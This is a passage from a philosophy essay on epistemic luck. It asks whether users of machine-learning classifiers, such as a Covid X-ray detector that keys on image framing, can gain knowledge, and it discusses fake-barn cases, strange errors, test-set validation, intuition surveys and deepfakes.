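But such a false assumption doesn't show that her luck is intervening. Suppose that the detector does examine the lungs but mistakes SARS for Covid, as in Vandenburgh's other example, and that the hospital has many SARS patients. The detector responds to the signs of Covid in Rosa's lungs, and Dr Lind believes the output. She is right about how the detector works and wrong only in assuming that it is reliable here. Henry makes the same kind of mistake if he assumes that whatever looks like a barn in this district is a barn. In both cases the instrument is sound but unreliable in its surroundings, so the luck is environmental. This case differs from the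 one with the framing because here Rosa's illness produced the output.

### When the doctor learns of the cue

Now suppose a colleague shows Dr Lind that the output follows the framing. Durán holds that a person may keep relying on a sign of reliability until a better one becomes available that would make them give up the belief. The colleague's evidence is such a sign. If Dr Lind still believes the detector about her next patient and turns out to be right, she doesn't know, because her belief isn't justified, and we don't need a theory of luck to explain this. The objection that shortcut answers lack justification therefore applies to her now, although it didn't before.

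A user doesn't always have to give up on a detector for good. Durán compares a program outside its usual conditions with eyesight in fog, when we stop relying on our eyes to recognise a barn until the fog clears. A hospital can stop using a detector that confuses SARS with Covid until the SARS patients have gone. But waiting won't help if the detector relies only on framing.

Knowing the cue can also make a poor instrument useful. Sosa describes a clock that works for only a few seconds at a time. Someone who trusts it only when they hear it ticking can learn the time from it, but someone who would trust it regardless can't, even while it is ticking. If a detector uses both the lungs and the framing, a doctor who knows this could crop every X-ray the same way and trust only the outputs for the cropped images.

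How much this helps depends on how well the doctor can separate good outputs from bad ones. Iizuka gives a simple model for conversational AI that also fits this case. Suppose a source is right with probability *a*, and the user accepts a true output, or rejects a false one, with probability *b*. The share of accepted outputs that are true is then:

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the share is 93%. If the user can do no better than chance, *b* is 50% and the share stays at 60%. Dr Lind was in that position before she learned of the cue.

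Iizuka also points out that we often don't take an instrument's reading at face value. When a clock shows six seconds past 1:55, we conclude that it is about 1:55. Dr Lind could likewise take "Covid" to mean only that the X-ray has a certain framing. She would then be right without luck, but would have learned nothing about Rosa's health.

### Strange errors

Even if the test score had held up at the hospital, Dr Lind might have needed to know more. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgments right and a program that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. On a simple form of reliabilism, a user has more justification for believing the program. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that this follows from its lower error count, because a network, like Roger with his cubes,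 can make strange errors. With human experts we can usually rely on the error count alone, because we make similar mistakes and know roughly what to expect.

Suppose, for example, that 800 of the 1,000 cases are clear-cut, that all 50 of the oncologist's mistakes are among the other 200, and that eight of the program's ten mistakes are in clear-cut cases. If the two disagree about a clear-cut case, we should believe the oncologist, although the program makes only a fifth as many mistakes overall. This is true even if the mistakes aren't strange. A reliabilist can reach the same conclusion by counting the errors in clear-cut cases separately.

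Vandenburgh replies that what matters is how likely such errors are where people use the model. That seems right about any single error. An absurd error may do less harm than an ordinary one, because a doctor would ignore the label "hippopotamus", while a false "Covid" label looks the same as a correct one.

But the reply assumes that somebody can estimate how likely the errors are. A traveller can ask whether a district has barn façades, but a doctor may not know which feature of her patients' X-rays to ask about. Strange errors weaken trust more than the error rate alone would, mainly because they make it hard to tell where that rate will hold.

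Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two difficulties with allowing only models whose outputs never stray more than a set distance from the truth: no finite number of tests could prove that a model meets the condition, and the rule might exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones. Durán also resists withdrawing trust after a single serious error. His example is BenevolentAI, which identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid. The drug worked well but can endanger patients with weak immune systems, and Durán still counts the system as reliable for everyone else.

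### The tester's drive

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives a model's developers and the authorities that use it the job of showing that it is reliable, because the people affected by its decisions can't be expected to have the expertise. Dr Lind therefore trusts the detector partly on the engineer's word.

The engineer tested the detector on X-rays from the same collections as the training images, and it scored, say, 95%. Grote and colleagues explain that if the test set is large, the score is unlikely to differ much from the detector's accuracy on the source of the images. This guarantee fails if the engineer has already used the test set to choose the detector, so the set can be used only once. With a large, unused test set, the engineer can know that the detector is right about roughly 95% of images from those collections. This knowledge doesn't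 depend on luck, even though the detector goes by the framing.

Such a test doesn't justify the further conclusion that the detector recognises Covid. A driver who wants to find out whether he can tell barns from façades might spend a day in a district without façades, looking behind every building he calls a barn. He would be right every time, but he would be right even if he couldn't tell them apart, so he would learn nothing about whether he can.

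Similarly, if every Covid image in the engineer's collections has one framing and every other image has another, a detector that uses the lungs and one that uses the framing can get the same score. Adding more of these images doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. A few Covid images with the other framing, or non-Covid images with the Covid framing, would be far more useful. Suppose a detector that uses the lungs is right about 90% of such images and one that uses the framing is right about 10%. If the engineer starts with even odds and the detector is right about all three it is tested on, the odds that it uses the lungs become 729 to 1. Even then, the engineer has checked only for a cue that somebody thought of. Duede notes that real data can contain a great many unusual cases, each rare but together common, and a test set can't cover them all.

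Rosa's detector relies on framing, so the engineer's belief that it recognises Covid is false and cannot be true by luck. If the engineer had instead tested a detector that does use the lungs, the belief would be true, and the detector's skill would explain its score. But Duede also points out that training often produces many models that look equally good in testing and behave very differently in use. The engineer could easily have tested one of the others and drawn the same conclusion. The engineer would therefore be in Henry's position, with detectors in place of barns and the test score in place of a barn's appearance from the road.

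Dr Lind would share that luck because she relies on the engineer's conclusion. The detector wouldn't, because it would respond to Rosa's lungs, and at a hospital without SARS patients its answer could not easily have been wrong. Dr Lind's luck in having a good detector also differs from Emma's luck in having a good history teacher. Emma's other teacher would never have mentioned the fact about Napoleon, whereas the other detectors would have given Dr Lind false beliefs about her patients. Her belief is safe if its basis is the output of this particular detector, but she chose to trust it because of its score, and the other detectors have the same score.

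## Whether fake-barn luck rules out knowledge

The comparison with Henry explains why the grass classifier doesn't know that a photograph from the hills shows a cow, but only if Henry doesn't know that he sees a barn. If he does know, and the classifier is like him in every relevant way, then it also knows that the photograph shows a cow, even though nine in ten of its "cow" labels in the hills are wrong. Anyone who can't accept that has to deny that Henry knows or find a relevant difference between him and the classifier.

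### Philosophers who think Henry knows

García Rodríguez sorts epistemologists by their reaction to the case. Goldman, Pritchard, John Greco and Alan Millar find it natural to say that Henry doesn't know, while Hetherington, William Lycan and John Turri find it natural to say that he does. Sosa and Navarro see some merit in both answers.

Sosa combines the two by distinguishing grades of knowledge. Henry has "animal knowledge", because his belief is true through his ability to recognise barns by sight. He doesn't know "full well", because that also requires the ability to judge whether he can rely on his eyes in the situation, and no such ability guided him.

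The grass classifier lacks the higher grade of knowledge even at home, since it never checks whether grass reliably indicates a cow in the photograph it is given. Engineers could make it decline to answer when a photograph looks unlike those from training, but that would probably help little in the hills, where an empty pasture looks much like a home pasture without the cow. Whether the classifier has animal knowledge depends on whether skill at detecting grass counts as an ability to be right about cows, which is doubtful regardless of how many fields are empty.

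Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that people in Henry's position have knowledge. In Murata's example, a boy sees a goat in a public square and believes that there is a goat there. Statues that look exactly like goats stand elsewhere in the square, out of his sight. Pritchard would say that the boy doesn't know there is a goat there, because he could easily have formed a false belief in the same way.

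Murata objects that no consistent meaning of "in the same way" gives Pritchard the verdicts he wants. The objection relies on a case by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. A detective is about to blame a murder on the victim's jilted lover when a large spider walks across a tiny clue she had overlooked, and the clue leads her to the real killer. Surely she knows who did it, but we get this result only if we hold the clue fixed, since without it she would have arrested the wrong man. If we likewise hold fixed the boy's view of this particular goat, he couldn't easily have been wrong either. If we instead count situations in which he has a similar view of a statue, Murata sees no good reason to exclude situations in which the detective has similar but misleading evidence. Murata thinks the simplest solution is to hold the evidence fixed in both cases and accept that the boy knows.

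The rule Pritchard already applies to Henry, which holds fixed how things appear to the person, seems to give both of his verdicts. The clue would hardly have been there if somebody else had committed the murder, so the detective could not easily have been wrong given that clue. The boy could easily have been wrong, because a statue would have looked the same to him. Murata's argument therefore depends on the assumption that seeing a goat and seeing a perfect copy give the boy different grounds. Some philosophers of perception accept this assumption, but it doesn't help the classifier. The classifier's ground is the grass, and the cow may still be missing when we hold the grass fixed.

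Murata's positive view may help the classifier more. Murata thinks a belief is knowledge if it is properly connected with the fact, whether or not it is safe. If the link between grass and cows is good enough, the classifier knows that there is a cow in one hill pasture even though it would be wrong about nine others like it. This seems to be a reason for keeping safety. When the connection is as loose as the one between grass and cows, something has to rule out beliefs of a kind that is mostly wrong, even if safety seems unnecessary in Henry's case, where seeing a barn is such a direct connection.

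van Riel (2016), in *Real Knowledge Undermining Luck*, accepts the usual verdict on Henry but denies that environmental luck always destroys knowledge. Suppose that Simon is driving through the district of façades. His partner Martha, who has been there before, has told him that there is either a barn or a church at a certain crossing. At that crossing he sees the only real barn in the district and believes, from its look alone, that it is a barn. He could easily have looked at a façade somewhere else and been fooled. But van Riel thinks that he knows, because Martha's information supports his belief even though he didn't use it. Luck should therefore be relative to everything that supports a belief, and not only to the method that produced it.

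This suggests that a user can learn something from a classifier's output that the classifier itself doesn't know. Suppose a farmer has told a warden in the hills that a certain field either has cows in it or has just been ploughed. The classifier labels a photograph of the field "cow". This label is as lucky as any other in the hills, but the warden can know that there are cows in the field because she knows that a ploughed field wouldn't get that label.

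### Fewer façades, or none

Gendler and Hawthorne suspect that philosophical tradition partly explains the verdict that Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. The verdict does weaken depending on where the façades are. Many people hesitate to say Henry knows when the district is full of them, but Goldman's façades in Sweden hardly seem to matter.

Pritchard considers a version with no façades, in which there could very easily have been many, perhaps because a film company cancelled its plans to build them last week. As Murata reports, Pritchard concedes that the sense that Henry doesn't know is weaker in the original fake-barn case than in the farmer's case, and weaker still in this version. He thinks this is because Henry's own ability does more to make his belief true than the farmer's does. Murata thinks Henry knows in both versions, and that we hesitate to say so because he was vulnerable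 to error, which is a shortcoming but not a lack of knowledge.

If closeness to error comes in degrees, we should expect such gradual changes. Closeness to error also changes gradually between the home collection and the hills. We can be confident that something is wrong with the classifier's verdicts in the hills without being confident that the problem is a lack of knowledge.

### What the public says

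Philosophers usually report their own reactions to Henry, but Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, surveyed 234 people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. In their story, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a farming district, and the townspeople have put up façades to keep tourists coming. Gerald drives through with his son, points at one of the surviving houses and says that it is a house. Some participants read that he had not yet passed any façades, others that he had passed many.

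Each participant then rated whether Gerald knew he had seen a cow, or whether he knew he had seen a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers excluded anyone who misunderstood the story, which left 169 people. The average ratings were as follows.

| Question | Gerald had passed no façades | Gerald had passed many façades |
|---|---|---|
| Does he know that he saw a cow? | 5.05 | 5.19 |
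| Does he know that he saw a house? | 4.11 | 4.51 |

People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but both averages were above the scale's midpoint. The number of façades he had passed made no significant difference. This doesn't show that the number in the district is irrelevant, since the district was the same in both versions.

Participants over 30 rated the house 3.64 on average and the cow 5.34, while younger ones rated the two almost equally. Later studies have not replicated this age difference. Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021), in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, gave the version with many façades to paid online workers in the United States who had no philosophy degree. Of the 348 who understood the story, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house, and the figure was the same for those above and below the median age. Earlier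 attempts by other researchers had also failed to find the difference.

These surveys seem to support the view that Henry knows. But Bergenholtz and colleagues also asked some participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen *more than one* real house. Of the 104 who said that he knew he had seen a house, and that it seemed to him he had seen several, 51.9% said that he knew he had seen several. The story mentions only one real house among the many façades he passed, so these participants apparently credited him with knowing something false. Bergenholtz and colleagues suggest that many people judge whether someone knows something by how things seem to that person, though they allow for other explanations. If they are right, people's saying that Henry knows is weak evidence that he does, since the same people might have said so if he had been looking at a façade.

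The order in which people read the cases may also matter. Colaço and colleagues report a study by Jennifer Wright in which most people attributed knowledge in the barn case when it followed the story of Mr Truetemp, but only a minority did when it followed a clear case of knowledge or of ignorance. Another team found that undergraduates' answers were stable regardless of which case came before.

Still, Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw found that people care whether a lucky event changes the reason a belief is true. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, point out that environmental luck threatens a belief without changing this reason. People therefore seem to notice the difference between Henry and the farmer, and tend to treat it as a difference between knowing and not knowing.

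Carter and colleagues tested whether philosophical training changes the answers. They recruited members of the public online and philosophers through blogs, and analysed the answers of 448 people. In one of their stories, a scientist named Kate wants to know why a chemical reaction occurred. Several identical-looking instruments lie on her table, and somebody has tampered with all but one. She happens to pick the one that works, and it correctly indicates that oxygen was the cause. In the control version, all the instruments work. Kate is in much the same position as the engineer who happens to test a detector that uses the lungs when other detectors with the same score do not.

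Participants rated how strongly they agreed that Kate *knows*, and that she *understands why*, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table combines ratings for her story and a similar one. "Graduate degree" means a master's or a doctorate in philosophy.

| Statement and group | Lucky version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| Knows, graduate degree | 4.73 | 5.49 |
| Knows, everyone else | 5.67 | 5.88 |
| Understands why, graduate degree | 5.35 | 5.24 |
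| Understands why, everyone else | 5.58 | 5.60 |

In another pair of stories, about learning a practical task, knowledge ratings among people with a graduate degree fell further, from 5.85 in the control version to 4.40 in the lucky one, while everyone else's hardly changed. Training is therefore associated with more doubt about lucky knowledge. But the trained group's average stayed above the midpoint even in the lucky versions, so it would be wrong to say that philosophers in general deny that people like Henry know. We also can't tell from these ratings whether trained readers see something that others miss or have just learned the standard answer.

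Both groups were *more* willing to say that a person knew how to do a task, such as changing a light bulb, when the person had learned it by luck from the only correct manual on a shelf of fakes. This result fits no one's theory, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one of these averages.

### Understanding as a test

The table's last two rows bear on Pritchard's earlier claim, made on other grounds, that understanding why something happened is compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck. In his example, which Murata retells, a man finds his house on fire and asks someone dressed as a fire officer what caused it. She correctly tells him it was faulty wiring. In one version she is a real officer, but the people around her are on their way to a fancy-dress party in the same uniform and would have given him a wrong answer. Pritchard thinks the man understands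 why the house is burning but doesn't know why. In the other version she is herself a partygoer whose answer happens to be right, and Pritchard thinks the man neither knows nor understands why the house is burning.

The claim is controversial. In the study by Carter and colleagues, the 24 people who rated their expertise in epistemology as high agreed less that the person understood in the lucky versions (4.64 on average) than in the controls (5.85), though a group this small can't settle much. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, found that luck only weakly affects whether the public attributes knowledge or understanding, and that the public is no more willing to attribute understanding than knowledge.

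The philosopher Stephen Grimm gives a counterexample. Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer touch a chestnut on an anvil, sees the chestnut shatter, and concludes that the blow shattered it. Usually the blacksmith heats the anvil and times his hammer so that it only grazes the chestnut as the heat makes it explode. Today he forgot to heat the anvil, so Becky is right. Grimm thinks she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered, even though the blow was the cause and she is lucky to be right only because the blacksmith usually heats the anvil.

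If Pritchard is right, however, his claim gives us a test for environmental luck, and the grass classifier seems to fail it. Henry still understands a good deal about barns when he is among the façades, but the classifier understands nothing about cows, so one might infer that its luck is intervening.

This doesn't follow, because understanding can persist in a bad environment only if it was there to begin with. The classifier doesn't understand cows even in its usual environment, where hardly any look-alikes could cause it to make mistakes. A classifier that recognises cows by their shape doesn't understand why a cow is in a field, and Henry doesn't learn why anything is so by seeing that a building is a barn. The test as it stands separates people from classifiers, whatever cue the classifier uses.

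A fairer version needs a believer who relies on grass and has some understanding to lose. Vera, who sorts blurred thumbnails by colour, fits if we suppose she knows why farmers keep cows on pasture. She correctly takes a green thumbnail from the hills to show a cow, and believes the cow is there to graze. If it is, she has the right explanation, as she would have had at home. If a film crew led the cow onto a football pitch, she is right that there is a cow but wrong about why it is there. She understands why the cow is there only in the first case, which matches the division between environmental and intervening luck. The classifier's lack of understanding therefore doesn't count against comparing its luck with Henry's.

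If someone tells Henry about the façades, he can check whether he is looking at a real barn, because he knows that a barn has a back wall and can go and look for it. The grass classifier can't use such a warning until an engineer retrains it.

### Deepfakes

The fake-barn case is so artificial that people may be unsure how to judge it. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, offers a more realistic one. Derek, a radiologist, checks a batch of lung scans. A hacker has used AI to add convincing tumours to all of them except the one Derek happens to look at, which he correctly judges to be free of tumours. Matthews concludes that Derek, like Henry, lacks knowledge.

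As Matthews tells it, the case doesn't quite put Derek in Henry's position. All the fakes show tumours, so none of them could have led Derek to call a diseased lung healthy. Like the classifier on the beach, he is unreliable in only one of his two verdicts. He would be in Henry's position if the one untouched scan showed a real tumour and he correctly identified it. Such fakes do fool radiologists. According to Matthews, those in the experiment behind the example misjudged the faked tumours about 90% of the time, and still did so 60% of the time after the researchers had told them about the fakes.

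Matthews then reduces the number of fakes to one. Derek is now very unlikely to be fooled, but he could easily have opened the faked scan instead, so on Pritchard's account he still lacks knowledge. Matthews argues that the same goes for anyone who watches genuine videos online, because they could always easily have watched a convincing fake instead. This leads to local scepticism, on which we would know hardly anything from online videos even if nearly all of them were genuine.

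Matthews thinks that a single façade in Henry's district would not have this effect, because a world with only one is far from the world of the original story. This seems mistaken, because the effect depends on how easily Henry could have looked at the façade, given the district he is actually in. He could have looked at one façade round the next bend as easily as a viewer could have picked one deepfake from a list of videos. So the scepticism, if it follows at all, isn't limited to video, and the same problem arose for the grass classifier at home.

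Greco avoids this problem by holding that a person has an ability if they are reliably right in the environment in question, which allows a few errors. Derek would then have knowledge in the version with one fake but not in the version with many, where he lacks the ability to identify tumours at all. This is close to Vandenburgh's threshold and gives a similar result for the grass classifier, which would have the ability at home but not in the hills. Matthews notes that Pritchard could also switch to probability, but would then face the lottery problem again.

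*Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) narrows the scepticism further. A fake video of a politician doesn't undermine what we learn from a video of a friend, just as fake barns don't undermine what Henry knows about tractors. Harris also asks whether fakes undermine knowledge by existing, by being easy to make, or by being likely to exist. Suppose a politician's opponents were about to release a fake video of her using a slur, but dropped the plan when a genuine one appeared. No fake exists, but viewers of the genuine video could very easily have been fooled. Yet if the ability to make fakes were enough to undermine knowledge, photographs would have stopped being a source of knowledge as soon as people could edit them. Harris therefore holds that the threat to knowledge depends on how likely fakes are to exist.

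That answer fits the classifier well. Suppose that one morning the camera on the hill road happens to pass only fields with cows in them. Every "cow" verdict is right, and none of the fields is a look-alike. But the camera was very likely to pass empty fields on that road, so on Harris's view the verdicts are no better than they would have been on any other day.
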